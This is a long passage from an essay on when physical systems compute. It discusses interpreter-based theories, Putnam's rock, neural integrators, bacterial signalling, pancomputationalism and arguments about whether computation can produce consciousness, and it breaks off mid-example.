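| Restating the problem | Treat 20 × 3 as 2 × 3, and remember the missing zero |
| Encoding | Find 2 on the fixed scale and 3 on the sliding one |
| Physical process | Push the slide until its 1 is beside the 2, which lays the two lengths end to end |
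| Decoding | Read the number on the fixed scale beside the 3, which is 6 |
| Restoring the answer | Put back the zero to get 60 |

A slide rule meets every requirement for being a computer while somebody is multiplying with it. If a child pushes the slide to the same position for fun, it moves the same way, but the slide rule isn't computing anything.

The idea that a computer needs a user is harder to accept for a laptop. Suppose its owner starts a program that will take all night to sort a long list, and then leaves the building. Horsman and colleagues say that if the interpreter goes away before decoding the result, the machine isn't computing, even though its physical changes are the same. They compare it with Egyptian hieroglyphs, which they say were only potentially a communication during the centuries when nobody could read them.

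If the owner returns at nine and reads the list, the cycle is complete and the whole run presumably counts as computing. Whether the laptop was computing at midnight therefore depends on what its owner does the next morning. This is odd, but other descriptions also depend on later events. For example, whether a goal in the tenth minute of a football match is the winning goal depends on the rest of the match.

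A more serious objection is that the theory confuses using a computer with computing. The laptop's fan is still running at midnight because the list is long and the program sorts slowly, and this explanation is just as good if the owner never comes back. The hieroglyphs don't support the theory much either, because the scholars who deciphered them found out what the scribes had written, so the inscriptions apparently had a message all along. Horsman and colleagues can reply that "potential computer" already covers what the laptop does by itself, and that every physical process would be a computation if we required nothing more. But the accounts in earlier sections also require more, such as a function or a limit on the mapping, and most of those accounts don't require the owner to return.

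Suppose that explorers find an alien machine with no manual. Fletcher says that they would have to develop a theory of its behaviour and test it in enough circumstances before they could compute with the machine. Until then they are experimenting. If they find the manual and check it against the machine, they can start computing sooner, although nothing inside the machine has changed. They might also learn something from the manual that they could not learn from any test, such as whether the builders took a high voltage to mean 1 or 0. Explorers who had guessed the opposite would still have been computing, but they would have computed a different function from the one the builders intended.

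It seems wrong that what a machine computes should change with our knowledge. The theory partly avoids this problem because it concerns the user's knowledge, not the onlooker's. Biologists accepted only in the 1960s, after much argument, that the waggle dance of honeybees carries information, but Horsman and colleagues consider the bees to have been communicating before then. By the same reasoning, the aliens computed with their machine long before any human found it.

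This doesn't help when the user is the one who lacks the knowledge. An engineer might set both toggles of a new half adder to 1 to see whether the red lamp comes on. The next day, now trusting the circuit, the engineer might set the same toggles to find out how many sheep there are. The currents are identical, but only the second run is a computation. Horsman and colleagues accept this result, writing that a device whose users aren't confident that the square closes "is not computing".

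Most laptop users have no theory of how their laptops work. Fletcher answers that the designers have one, and that users and designers belong to the same community of knowers. So a theory of what makes something a computer can't require each user to have tested the device, only that someone suitably connected to the user has.

### What can be an interpreter?

If every computation needs an interpreter outside it, and interpreting is always computing, then each interpreter needs another, in an infinite regress. Which of these assumptions is open to question depends on who or what is proposed as the interpreter.

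The most obvious user is a person. Stepney and Kendon (2020), in *The representational entity in physical computing*, describe someone who has two apples in one hand and three in the other and uses a calculator to find the total. The person encodes the question by pressing keys and decodes the 5 on the display as five apples. The theory makes no use of the person's consciousness and doesn't even require an intention to compute. According to Horsman and colleagues, we can watch a student with a calculator and test the hypothesis that information is going in and coming out. Fletcher objects that the example works only if we already assume the student has intentions, and that Horsman and colleagues give no general test for encoding.

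A person inside the system needn't be the interpreter. Before electronic machines, "computers" were groups of people who each did one small, repetitive part of a long calculation. They were part of the physical process, and the interpreter was whoever set the problem and collected the answer. The same is true of people who play an online game without knowing that scientists designed it to help sequence ash tree genes.

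Stepney and Kendon consider a case in which the person with the apples does the sum mentally. The person puts their brain into a suitable state, lets it run, and reads off the result. The interpreter is no longer outside the computer, which is one way to stop the regress. However, if the brain also computes when it reads the result, that second computation needs an interpreter too. Saying that the person interprets it doesn't explain how they do so.

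Animals show that interpreters can differ in what they can interpret. If a cat walks across a keyboard and types a program that solves a differential equation, Horsman and colleagues deny that the cat is solving the equation, because a cat can't encode or decode such things. An animal might manage a simpler task. Suppose a pigeon learns to set the half adder's toggles according to which of two seed trays are full, and flies to a third tray only when the red lamp comes on. At most, the pigeon uses the circuit to find out whether both trays are full; it doesn't treat the lamp as the number two. The circuit is therefore an AND gate for the pigeon, although it is an adder for the farmer. We can say this without knowing whether pigeons are conscious. As with people, whether a regress begins depends on whether the pigeon's recognition of the lamp is a computation.

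Machines can also encode and decode. Communication engineers routinely treat circuits and light detectors as senders and receivers of messages, and Horsman and colleagues see no reason why an AI system couldn't use a pocket calculator. The AI system could even run the ash-tree game, with human players as parts of its computer. *When does a control system compute?* (2026) applies the theory to controllers and includes the interpreter's physical state in the cycle alongside the computer's. Nothing in that cycle has to be conscious. Lerchner, by contrast, holds that an interpreter must have experiences. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) develops Lerchner's criticism of computational theories of mind.

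A machine that interprets by running a program raises the regress, because the program is itself a computation and so would need its own interpreter. Stepney and Kendon suggest that the equipment a controller commands might stand in for the "ultimate" interpreter. That wording suggests a chain that ends with the people who wanted the equipment controlled. On the alternative view, the AI system can decode the calculator's display whether or not anything decodes the AI system. Its reading is then a physical process that may or may not count as a computation, and the chain need not continue.

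The last candidate is a later part of the same system. Stepney and Kendon describe a bacterium with a receptor at the front and a motor at the back. When the receptor detects food, it releases a chemical. This starts a series of reactions that produce a second chemical at the rear, which switches on the motor. They regard the bacterium as the interpreter of its own signal. Their evidence is that different species use different chemicals to do this, so the chemical matters because of what it signals. By contrast, they say that photosynthesis only moves energy around and isn't a computation.

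That evidence looks too weak. Some bicycles transmit the rider's effort through a chain, others through a belt or a shaft, but none of these parts carries a signal. Stepney and Kendon could say that a bicycle chain moves energy, as photosynthesis does, but they would then be relying on the difference between signalling and moving energy rather than on variety in materials. Fletcher also thinks such variety is at most a sign of representation.

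If the bacterium qualifies, the regress stops, because the motor responds to the chemical by turning and doesn't produce a further result that something else must interpret. But interpreters then become very common. The arm that moved when the gate's output was high would be one, and so would any part of a laptop that acts on another part's output. Suppose the owner's sorting program passes its list to a second program, which deletes the duplicates. The laptop in the empty room then contains an interpreter for the sorted list, so it computes after all. Horsman and colleagues resist this conclusion for machines that people design, and say that a laptop needs a human to complete the cycle. It is hard to see why the laptop's second program can't complete the cycle if a bacterium's motor can.

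Whether to count later parts also matters outside this theory. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that one may want a theory of consciousness to rely on representations without relying on any later parts that use them. This is impossible if something must have a user to be a representation.

### Is the mapping as loose as Putnam's?

Dehghani and Caterina (2023), in *Physical Computing*, object that the theory sets no limit on how people may map physical states to abstract ones, so it may face the same problem as Putnam's account. Adding an interpreter doesn't obviously help, because someone could still choose an encoding that lets them read the moves of a chess program from the states of a rock.

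Horsman and colleagues answer by comparing the rock to a stopped clock. We can "read" the correct time from a stopped clock if we use a second clock to work out what its hands stand for at the moment, but the stopped clock has measured nothing. A clock that runs five minutes slow does measure the time, because we only have to add five minutes. They conclude that the person with the rock did all the computing while constructing the mapping, and could have used any other rock.

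Fletcher agrees about the rock but can't find a rule in the theory that excludes it. He asks whether counting the work that went into the mapping means we must also count the work that went into designing the computer that produced the mapping. This second regress could exclude ordinary laptops, since other computers helped to design them.

The regress seems avoidable if we count only the work that each new question requires. Engineers design a laptop's encoding once and it works for any list, whereas the rock needs a new mapping each time. Horsman and colleagues already have most of this answer, because they ask for a general encoding that needs no adjustment after the run. But this answer doesn't exclude the box that seemed to factor numbers, because the box's decoder is also general and needs no adjustment. To exclude it, the theory needs a limit on how much computing a decoder may do.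 The slow clock suggests roughly "a small amount", which isn't yet precise enough to be a limit.

Dehghani and Caterina propose that encoding and decoding should undo each other. A half adder fails the strict form of this requirement, because 4.8 volts and 5.2 volts both decode as 1, and encoding 1 can't restore both. They allow a looser version for this sort of reason. But neither version seems to rule out the rock, since a mapping that gives each of the rock's temperatures its own symbol is perfectly reversible.

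#### Fletcher's repair

Fletcher restricts interpreters to agents, which must be able to do three things:

- understand the abstract objects and the mappings
- observe the device's result and compare it with the predicted one
- gather evidence about whether the theory of the device is correct

Rocks can do none of these, so they can't interpret themselves. An agent may use only mappings that it can directly grasp, which excludes the enormous tables needed to interpret a rock as a chess program. The agent's purposes also determine how much error is acceptable. Fletcher leaves the question of which animals and machines are agents to cognitive science, and he thinks the answer won't depend on anyone's opinion.

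A drawback of this restriction is that bacteria no longer count as computers, and Fletcher suggests that perhaps they don't compute "by and for themselves", even if we find it useful to describe them that way. The pigeon probably doesn't count either. The restriction also doesn't rule out every bad mapping, because a person can easily grasp how to factor 91 and could do it while reading the slip.

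Fletcher's treatment of mistakes is also unsettled. He credits the original theory with explaining how a computation can go wrong, for example when a laptop overheats and leaves the range in which its theory holds. But his own version requires the device to give a good enough answer for every input to the function, and he concludes that unsuccessful computations aren't computations. A calculator that gets only 2 + 2 wrong would then not be adding at all.

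### Norms that we impose

Schweizer keeps the loose mapping and stops trying to distinguish real computers from false ones. On his view, to call a device an adder is to hold it to a rule that we have chosen. He compares this with chess, where a losing player who throws the opponent's queen out of the window breaks the rules of the game but no law of physics. Similarly, a burning desktop computer still obeys the laws of physics but fails to run its word processor.

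Suppose a device gives the right sum for 50,000 test inputs, but a hidden fault makes it give wrong answers for some larger inputs. We can say that it adds and makes mistakes, or that it computes some other function without error. Schweizer thinks no fact decides between these descriptions. On the mechanistic account, the device's purpose would settle the question, but he replies that its purpose also comes from people, and that natural selection does not supply purposes.

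Schweizer does distinguish useful mappings from useless ones. A mapping is useful if we can learn something from it that we didn't put in ourselves. A laptop's mapping is useful because we don't know the sorted list until we read it, but the mapping for Putnam's rock isn't, because we had to know the whole run to construct it. Horsman and colleagues use almost the same test to separate computing from not computing, while Schweizer uses it only to separate useful computations from useless ones. He doesn't mind that the useless ones exist. There are also unlimited ways to number the oxygen molecules in a room, and we ignore them all, but we care about numbering the people in a country when a census is due.

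This view explains why nobody pays for a rock to compute with. It also fits the case of the empty room, because the laptop's states follow the program whether or not anyone looks. It is less convincing about why some programs explain the laptop's behaviour and others don't. If the laptop counts as running a fast sorting program under some useless mapping, we need a reason why that program doesn't explain how long the laptop takes. The mapping's uselessness to us isn't obviously the right reason, since the laptop would be just as slow if we had no use for it.

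### Depending on a perspective

Curtis-Trudel instead makes a system's computational identity depend on a labelling scheme, his term for a particular way of regarding the system's states as computational. He argues that a system has exactly one computational identity relative to each scheme. The AND and OR readings of the two-voltage gate belong to different schemes, so they don't conflict. The context determines which scheme is relevant, as when an engineer wants to know why one laptop sorts faster than another.

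The accounts disagree about two of the cases:

| | Rock with Putnam's mapping | Laptop in an empty room |
|---|---|---|
| Horsman and colleagues | Doesn't compute | Doesn't compute unless something decodes the result |
| Schweizer | Computes, but to no purpose | Computes |
| Curtis-Trudel | Computes relative to a scheme that hardly any context makes relevant | Computes relative to the usual scheme |

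A description that depends on an interpreter can still be wrong. Whether a church is on the left depends on which way we are facing, but someone who faces north can still be wrong about it. Similarly, if a person adopts "high is 1" and calls the gate an OR gate, a voltmeter will show that they are mistaken. Computation becomes arbitrary only if we also let people choose any scheme and treat every choice as equally good for every purpose.

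Curtis-Trudel's view is weakest on what a context consists of, and Coelho Mollo's objection to perspective-based accounts seems to apply here. If the engineer should group voltages as the laptop's own circuits do, then the circuits seem to determine the grouping and the engineer's perspective adds nothing. If any interest can determine the grouping, then someone with a strange enough interest can make the rock run a word processor. Curtis-Trudel could accept that the circuits determine the grouping but hold that the perspective determines the labels, since no later part of the laptop responds to a high voltage as a 1 rather than a 0.

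## Do systems that nobody built compute?

Isaac, the pupil who threw an apple a thousand times and plotted its height, has a classmate called Emmy who solved the same homework problem with a pencil. If we ignore the air, the apple leaves the ground at 15 metres per second and gravity takes 9.8 metres per second off its upward speed every second. Emmy integrates twice, which means that she works out a running total from a rate of change:

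```
speed:    v(t) = 15 − 9.8t
height:   x(t) = 15t − 4.9t²
```

Her curve peaks at about 11.5 metres after a second and a half, and so does Isaac's, apart from small differences due to drag and imprecise measurement.

Emmy certainly integrated, since she got each line from the one before by a rule for integrals. Isaac only threw, measured and drew. If anything integrated in his case, it was probably the apple, in the sense that its height at any moment is the running total of its speed up to then. Anything that moves integrates in this sense, and so does a bath filling from a tap. It seems best to say that Isaac used the apple to solve the equation, which leaves open whether the apple computed anything.

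Engineers have built machines on Isaac's principle. Shagrir describes the differential analyser, which integrates with wheels and discs and can solve the equation for a weight bouncing on a spring. Lord Kelvin's tide-predicting machine of 1873 used toothed wheels to imitate the motions of the sun, moon and earth. Almost everyone would agree that these machines computed. They are more flexible than the apple, since an operator can set the analyser for a stiffer spring, while Isaac can change the speed of his throw but not the strength of gravity. That may not rule the apple out as a computer, since a half adder isn't flexible either.

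### Known and unknown decodings

Wolpert and Korbel call a system a "constructed computer" if people designed and built it to carry out a particular computation, and so know in advance how to decode its states. With a "non-constructed" computer, such as a brain, an insect colony or a single cell, a scientist has to infer a decoding or impose one. Some systems fall between the two. Someone who alters a natural turbulent flow to make it perform a different computation has built only part of the computer. Nobody built Isaac's apple, but he decided before the first throw that its height in metres would stand for x.

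A scientist who infers a system's decoding can be wrong about it, whereas one who imposes a decoding has simply chosen it. According to Wolpert and Korbel, researchers studying natural systems often choose a decoding that gives the system some desired ability, such as the ability to run any program. Finding such a decoding proves that the system could serve as a computer, but not that it was already computing.

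#### Adding with molecules

One of their examples is a network of chemical reactions in which some reactions have an inhibitor, a substance that must be absent for the reaction to happen. Networks of this kind can compute any function from whole numbers to whole numbers that a Turing machine can. They do it by imitating a register machine, which has a few stores that each hold a whole number, and instructions for adding 1 to a store or taking 1 away. This program adds the number in store A to the number in store B:

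1. If A is empty, stop. Otherwise take 1 from A and go to instruction 2.
2. Add 1 to B and go back to instruction 1.

In a chemical version, the number of A molecules gives the contents of store A, and likewise for B. One extra molecule marks the place in the program. It is L1 at the first instruction, L2 at the second and H when the program has stopped. Three reactions are enough:

```
L1 + A  →  L2
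L2      →  L1 + B
L1      →  H         (only if no A is present)
```

Starting with two A molecules and three B molecules, the network runs like this:

| Marker | A molecules | B molecules |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 3 |
| L2 | 1 | 3 |
| L1 | 1 | 4 |
| L2 | 0 | 4 |
| L1 | 0 | 5 |
| H | 0 | 5 |

The five B molecules at the end give the sum. A inhibits the third reaction. Without this inhibition, the marker could turn into H while some A remained, and the network might stop at 3 or 4.

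Every instruction here corresponds to a reaction, and every state of the machine to its own mixture of molecules, so the network nearly meets Wolpert and Korbel's definition of emulation. The only difficulty is that their formula assumes the machine and the chemicals keep the same time, while molecules meet at irregular intervals. They mention that a more complicated version could allow for this, but don't write it out.

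A far simpler reaction also adds. If each A molecule turns into a B molecule, two A molecules and three B molecules end up as five B molecules. Reactions like that occur in ponds and stomachs. The decoding can be stated in one line, involves no addition and works for any pair of numbers, so limits on the mapping don't rule out the claim that a pond adds. Anyone who denies that a pond adds has to point to something else it lacks, such as a function, content or a user.

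#### Why the fluid computers fail the definition

Mathematicians have also constructed flows of idealised fluids that they call "Turing complete". For each starting configuration of a universal Turing machine, there is a point in the fluid and a region elsewhere such that the path through the point enters the region if and only if the machine halts.

Wolpert and Korbel point out that we can learn from this whether the machine halts, but not its output. To add 2 and 3, we would have to build a proposed answer into each starting point and follow a separate path for "halts with 0", "halts with 1", and so on. Only the path for 5 ever arrives. We can't try the answers one after another, because we can't tell a path that will never arrive from one that is slow. The trials have to run side by side, with a second system to detect which one succeeded, and nobody has included that system in the flow.

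The flows also lack a decoding that assigns a set of fluid states to each intermediate state of the Turing machine. The chemical network has such a decoding for its mixtures. Wolpert and Korbel don't count this as a mistake, since the mathematicians had other aims.

### A circuit that keeps track of the eyes

When you turn your head to the left, your eyes turn to the right at the same speed, which keeps the scene steady. Canals behind the ears detect the head's movement. A brainstem circuit called the neural integrator receives signals that encode how fast the eyes should turn and produces signals that encode where they should point. Suppose the eyes have to turn at 20 degrees per second for half a second, a total of 10 degrees. If the output cells fire three more impulses per second for each degree, their rate has to rise by 30 impulses per second and stay there after the velocity signal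 ends.

People can hold their eyes still in complete darkness for dozens of seconds, with a drift usually under one degree per second. Theorists model this with a network that has a continuous line of stable states. A velocity signal moves the network along this line, and the network stays where the signal leaves it, like a ball pushed along a level trough. Each state corresponds to an eye position, and states further apart correspond to positions further apart. Damage to the circuit is like tilting the trough, and it makes the eyes drift back towards one point.

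Shagrir uses this circuit as a model case of computing. It implements integration. Its inputs represent the eye's velocity, its outputs represent the eye's position, and the relation between inputs and outputs mirrors the relation between the eye's real velocity and position.

The mirroring helps explain why the circuit integrates and doesn't, say, multiply. It also guides research. In 1968 the neuroscientist David Robinson reported that some cells fire in proportion to head velocity and others in proportion to eye position, and concluded that an integrator must lie between them. Shagrir argues that this conclusion follows only if we assume that the circuit mirrors the eye, but that seems to underrate the recordings. If one firing rate is proportional to velocity and the other to position, the second must be the running total of the first, apart from a constant factor and a starting value.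 The mirroring then follows from the two codes and isn't an extra assumption.

Researchers rely more on the assumption where the recordings are patchier. Some animals can find their way home without any outside cues, and researchers take it for granted that these animals' brains integrate velocity somewhere, even if several regions share the task. Wolpert and Korbel warn that this style of research presupposes that we know which task the system performs well, which we don't know for most natural systems.

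#### Does the circuit need an interpreter?

The content of the eye signals doesn't seem to come from an onlooker. The canals drive the inputs and the motor neurons turn the outputs into a pull on the eye, whether or not a neuroscientist is recording. Error is also possible, since a weak muscle might turn the eye 7 degrees when the circuit's output was the one for 10. But these facts fit several contents equally well, including "the eye is at 10 degrees", "turn the eye to 10 degrees" and "pull this hard". We need a theory of content to choose between them, and Shagrir expects different theories to suit different computing systems.

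This case is also unusually easy because it runs from a sense organ to a muscle. Someone who lies still with closed eyes and imagines a dancing elephant is neither sensing an elephant nor moving, so it is much harder to say what makes those brain states about elephants. The argument for computing without an outside interpreter is therefore strongest for the parts of the nervous system close to the sense organs and muscles.

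#### The same circuit without the eye

In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, Egan says that explanations of this sort have two stages. The theorist first proposes that a system computes some mathematical function, then explains how computing it in the system's normal environment amounts to exercising the ability in question. In the eye-movement system, for example, Egan (2018) holds that the states literally represent numbers, the inputs and outputs of integration. She treats the claim that these numbers measure degrees of rotation as part of an informal gloss. In the *precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she adds that the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.

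If a surgeon moved the circuit to a part of the brain where it turned walking speed into distance walked, then on Egan's view it would perform the same computation as before. Shagrir could agree, because he accepts that many changes of content don't change the computation, but he would say that we now need a different explanation of why integrating is the right thing to do. Egan's second stage also supplies one. The two therefore disagree about whether the eye is part of the computational theory or an addition to it, and it is hard to see how recordings from the circuit could settle that.

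A mechanist can also leave out the numbers. A tank whose level rises with the inflow could do the circuit's job if someone connected it properly, and a slow leak would produce the same drift. Such a tank differs from an ordinary bath in having the job of keeping track.

### Cells and slime moulds

Horsman, Kendon and colleagues (2017), in *Abstraction and Representation in Living Organisms*, extend abstraction/representation theory to systems with no person in them. When researchers use a slime mould to find the shortest path between points, they call it "designed computing", because the researchers do the encoding and decoding. The mould is therefore in the same position as Isaac's apple. An organism computes "intrinsically" only if the interpreter is part of the organism.

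Their main example is the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which swims forward while its motor turns one way and tumbles when the motor reverses. When food becomes scarcer, its receptors cause a protein called CheY to pick up a phosphate group, and enough CheY in this form at the motor makes the bacterium tumble. A slower reaction adjusts the receptors to recent conditions, giving the cell a short memory that lets it detect changes, whereas the eye circuit adds them up. If the recent average is 10 units of food, the cell keeps swimming when the present level is 12, but at 8 it tumbles and sets off in a random new direction.

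In another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, the same form of CheY promotes smooth swimming. This is a counterpart in nature of the gate that computes AND or OR depending on the labels, but here the motor determines what the signal does. *Rhodobacter sphaeroides* also has receptors for nutrients inside the cell, so its behaviour depends on both hunger and food, like that of the rodents Fresco imagined.

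Such variety is weak evidence of signalling, as the comparison with bicycle chains and belts showed. Horsman and colleagues grant that it isn't sufficient, and even allow that photosynthesis could use other energy carriers. A better test seems to be whether the effect depends on a pattern that other materials could carry or on the substance itself. A molecule that fitted a bacterium's receptors but had no food value could steer the bacterium without feeding it, so steering depends only on the pattern. Digestion depends on the substance, because it feeds the bacterium.

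The genetic code passes a similar test. The DNA triplet TGA normally marks the end of a protein, but in vertebrate mitochondria it stands for the amino acid tryptophan. Small molecules that bind to a triplet at one end and an amino acid at the other determine how the cell reads its triplets. Synthetic biologists have altered the code to add an amino acid.

It remains unclear whether reading a code or passing on a signal is enough for computing. Horsman and colleagues describe signalling as a kind of computation whose output is the same as its input. They call the bacterium's control system a clear example of computation, but leave open how much processing a cell must do before it computes intrinsically. The bacterium compares the present with the recent past, which is more than passing on a signal, so if any cell computes, there is a good case that this one does. The case for the slime mould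 is weaker until someone finds a part of it that uses a signal about the path, as the bacterium's motor uses CheY.

### If everything computes

Some philosophers and physicists accept that ponds add and rocks compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts versions of pancomputationalism by how many computations they ascribe to each system and by why they ascribe them. One reason is that computing lies in the eye of the beholder. Another is that everything has a causal structure, and a third is that every physical state carries information. Shagrir adds a much weaker version of his own. Each makes a different difference to the claim that the brain is a computer:

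| Version | What it says of every physical system | Cost to "the brain is a computer" |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | It performs every computation, or at least a vast number if it is complex enough | The claim no longer separates brains from anything else |
| Limited | It performs at least one computation, as a matter of fact | Only the particular computation can explain anything |
| Very limited (Shagrir) | It could compute under some circumstances | None, but someone must show that the brain meets the conditions now |
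| Ontic | It is part of a universe that is itself a computer | The brain computes because it is physical, not because it thinks |

In an early argument for the unlimited version, the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss suggested that the microscopic activity in a pail of water might, by chance, briefly match the program of a human mind. If such a match were enough for the pail to run the program, nobody could explain thinking by saying that the brain runs it.

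Limited pancomputationalism is less of a threat to the computational view of the brain. Chalmers, who accepts it, points out that a stomach can compute without its digestion being a computation. A silicon copy with the same pattern of states would digest nothing, whereas a silicon integrator with the right connections could hold an eye steady. So a supporter of the computational view can accept that rocks compute and make the stronger claim that the brain does its cognitive work because it has a pattern of states that other materials could share. Researchers would have to test this claim for each ability separately. It is plausible for the eye circuit but false for the brain's release of hormones.

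Piccinini objects that the limited version still ascribes far too many computations to each system. Modellers can divide a brain or a galaxy into large or small cells and use long or short time steps, and each model gives a different computational description. We have some reason to prefer one description of the eye circuit, since the motor neurons respond to firing rates and not to the position of every atom. A galaxy has no part that responds selectively to the rest of it.

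The ontic version comes from physics. Konrad Zuse and Edward Fredkin proposed that the universe is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell updates by a fixed rule based on the states of its neighbours. Later writers proposed that the universe is a quantum computer instead. According to the encyclopedia, there is little positive evidence for either proposal. Even if one were right, cognitive scientists would still have to find out whether the brain integrates eye velocity, because the fundamental rule would be the same in a brain and in a stomach.

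In the table below, "yes" means the system performs at least one computation. Where supporters of an account haven't discussed a system, the verdict comes from applying their conditions to it.

| | Any mapping | Causal mapping (Chalmers) | Robust mapping (Anderson and Piccinini) | Semantic (Shagrir) | Mechanistic (Piccinini) | Interpreter needed (Horsman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
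| **Laptop** | Yes: every program, under some mapping | Yes: its parts cause the right steps | Yes: voltages are as informative as their symbols | Yes: users supply content | Yes: people built it to compute | Only if something encodes and decodes |
| **Brain** | Yes: some mapping fits | Yes: rich causal structure | Yes, if some mapping passes the test | Yes: its states represent things like eye position | Yes: processing signals is its function | Yes, if part of it interprets |
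| **Cell** | Yes: some mapping fits | Yes: reliable signalling steps | Yes, if some mapping passes the test | Only if its signals represent | Probably: its signals have the job of steering | It signals; the threshold for computing is open |
| **Stomach** | Yes: some mapping fits | Yes, but digestion isn't computing | Meant to be no | No: no content | No: its job concerns particular substances | No: no interpreter |
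| **Thrown apple** | Yes: some mapping fits | Yes: lawful motion | Perhaps: height and speed match the solution | Only if someone like Isaac gives it content | No: no lasting function | Yes for Isaac, no in a game of catch |
| **Rock** | Yes: every program, under some mapping | Yes, but only simple machines | Not by warming in the sun | No: no content | No: no function | No: no interpreter |

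## If computation depends on an interpreter, can it produce a mind?

Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computation is enough to give a system a mind. Some critics use the role of the interpreter to argue against it. Their argument concerns experience in particular, meaning what it is like to see red or have toothache:

1. What a system computes depends on an interpreter.
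2. Whether a system has experiences doesn't depend on an interpreter.
3. If a system had experiences because of what it computes, an interpreter could change whether it has them by reading it differently.
4. So systems don't have experiences because of what they compute.

If adding caused pain, the half adder would be in pain for anyone who took the green lamp as the ones digit, but not for anyone who swapped the labels. Pain doesn't seem to depend on interpretation in this way, since a person with a toothache has it however anyone interprets their nerves. The forum post *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* explicitly assumes premise 2, that for any physical process there is an objective fact about whether it has an experience and which one. Someone who thinks talk of experience is only a useful way to describe behaviour could deny this, but the dispute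 below is mainly about premise 1.

"What a system computes" can mean the labels given to a pattern or the pattern itself. Boiling water is 100 degrees on one scale and 212 on another, but its temperature causes scalds whichever scale people choose. The argument that computation can't produce a mind because it depends on an interpreter works only if what depends on the interpreter is also what functionalists think produces experience.

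### Dancing with pixies

Mark Bishop's argument against functionalism assumes that the view is true and derives an absurd result. Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it*, calls it "Dancing with Pixies". He devised it in response to the engineer Kevin Warwick, who liked to say that his small learning robots were as conscious as a slug. It goes like this:

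1. Suppose that a robot has experiences because of the program it runs. Record everything its sensors pick up over a few minutes.
2. Once we know the inputs, the program has only one series of states to go through. Turing's three-position wheel is a small example. If the brake is on for the first tick and off after that, the wheel goes through positions 1, 1, 2, 3, 1.
3. Take a digital counter, like the one that shows a car's mileage, and map its readings to those positions:

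| Counter | 000000 | 000001 | 000002 | 000003 | 000004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

4. A counter with enough digits can match the robot's whole run in the same way.
5. A rock can replace the counter, because on Putnam's premise it is never in the same total state twice.
6. So if going through that series of states gave the robot experiences, the rock has them too.

Bishop concludes that either every ordinary object is conscious or running a program isn't enough for consciousness. The first option is stranger than ordinary panpsychism, the view that everything has some kind of experience. Since someone could map the same rock to any run of any program, the rock would have every experience that a program can produce at once.

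Step 6 is the weak point. A functionalist can say that the robot's experiences depend on how its parts act on one another and on what they would have done with other inputs, and the counter reproduces neither. Bishop's argument about unused branches doesn't answer this objection, because the rock also lacks the interactions between parts. The overall argument therefore works against anyone who thinks a bare series of states is enough, but not against Chalmers, who requires much more.

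### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner attacks functionalism from the opposite direction. Lerchner is a researcher at Google DeepMind, but he presents the argument as his own, not his employer's. He avoids the conclusion that a rock is conscious by denying that anything computes in itself. Searle had already said that syntax isn't intrinsic to physics, and Lerchner tries to explain where it comes from.

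He separates two processes that people often confuse. The first is the physical process of reaching a stable state, as when a transistor settles at 5 volts. The second, which he calls "alphabetization", is treating that state as one of a fixed set of symbols, such as 0 and 1. He thinks that only an interpreter, which he calls a "mapmaker", can do this. If a voltage rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and the mapmaker counts both as the same symbol, the physical change doesn't affect the computation.

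Lerchner's main example is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the key used to read it, the series could be Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, a stream of share prices, the symphony played backwards or noise. Nothing in the physics favours one reading over the others. He uses the example against Piccinini, arguing that a mechanism can supply stable states but not the alphabet.

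He also reverses the order in which functionalists think minds arise:

```
functionalists:  physics → computation → consciousness
Lerchner:        physics → consciousness → concepts → computation
```

Consciousness comes second in Lerchner's order because he thinks concepts are made out of experience. A person forms the concept of red by seeing many red things and keeping what they have in common. A program can sort pictures by colour, but on his view it has found only a dense region in its data and has no concept of red. Symbols come last, when somebody assigns a physical token to a concept. Explaining consciousness by computation would then be circular, because computation depends on symbols that a conscious being has assigned.

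Lerchner concedes a lot in the first of these steps. If a circuit settles into stable states by itself, and each state reliably leads to the next, the circuit has a pattern before anybody assigns symbols to it. In a working circuit, the next gate also responds the same way to 2.0 and 2.1 volts, so the circuit itself groups those voltages together. A functionalist who cares only about this pattern can accept Lerchner's claim that the alphabet of symbols depends on an interpreter.

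The Beethoven example is also unusually easy because it involves only a single series of voltages. Suppose the series runs 2, 5, 3, and an experimenter changes the 5 to a 4 as the device runs. If the device is playing back a stored list, the next voltage is still 3. If it is calculating each share price from the one before, the next voltage changes. The two devices produce the same series when left alone, but they work differently. The experimenter can discover this difference without a key, but needs one to say that the voltages are about shares.

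### Labels, divisions and scales

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, build their reply on this difference. They accept that labels depend on an interpreter, and that any theory which bases consciousness on labels fails. But they distinguish three choices that someone makes in working out what a system computes:

| Choice | Example: the half adder with the delayed wire |
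|---|---|
| Labels | Calling the high voltage 1 or calling it 0 |
| Division: where the system ends, which variables describe it, and which changes an experimenter may make | Treating the voltage on the wire as the state, and leaving out the temperature of the casing |
| Scale: how finely to distinguish the states | Using two ranges of voltage or hundreds of exact values |

Their test is whether an experiment could show that the choice was wrong. Suppose one engineer calls the high voltage 1 and another calls it 0. Both expect a low voltage to follow a high one, so no experiment can favour either. The circuit's high voltages run from 4.8 to 5.2 volts, but a third engineer draws the line between the two states at 4.9 and predicts that the circuit will go high after anything below the line and low after anything above it. At 4.85 volts, the circuit goes low, so the prediction is false.

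Lerchner could answer that choosing which changes to try is also a way of choosing an alphabet. Ma and Kanai reply that the two choices differ in whether evidence from the system can show them to be wrong. This seems right, and it is enough to show that causes need not depend on an interpreter just because labels do.

The third choice is the most ambitious part of their account. They say that once somebody has fixed a reasonable division, the system's own behaviour can determine the scale. One measure they mention is the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's effective information. To calculate it, we set the system to each of its states equally often and measure, in bits, how much knowing the state we set reduces our uncertainty about the next one.

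Take a memory cell with four possible voltages. Three of them are low, and noise moves the cell among these three at random. The fourth is high, and the cell stays there. If we treat all four as separate states, the next state is equally likely to be any of them, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing that we set a particular low voltage still leaves three possibilities, or 1.585 bits, and we set a low voltage three times in four. If we group the low voltages together, there are two states and each one stays as it is:

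```
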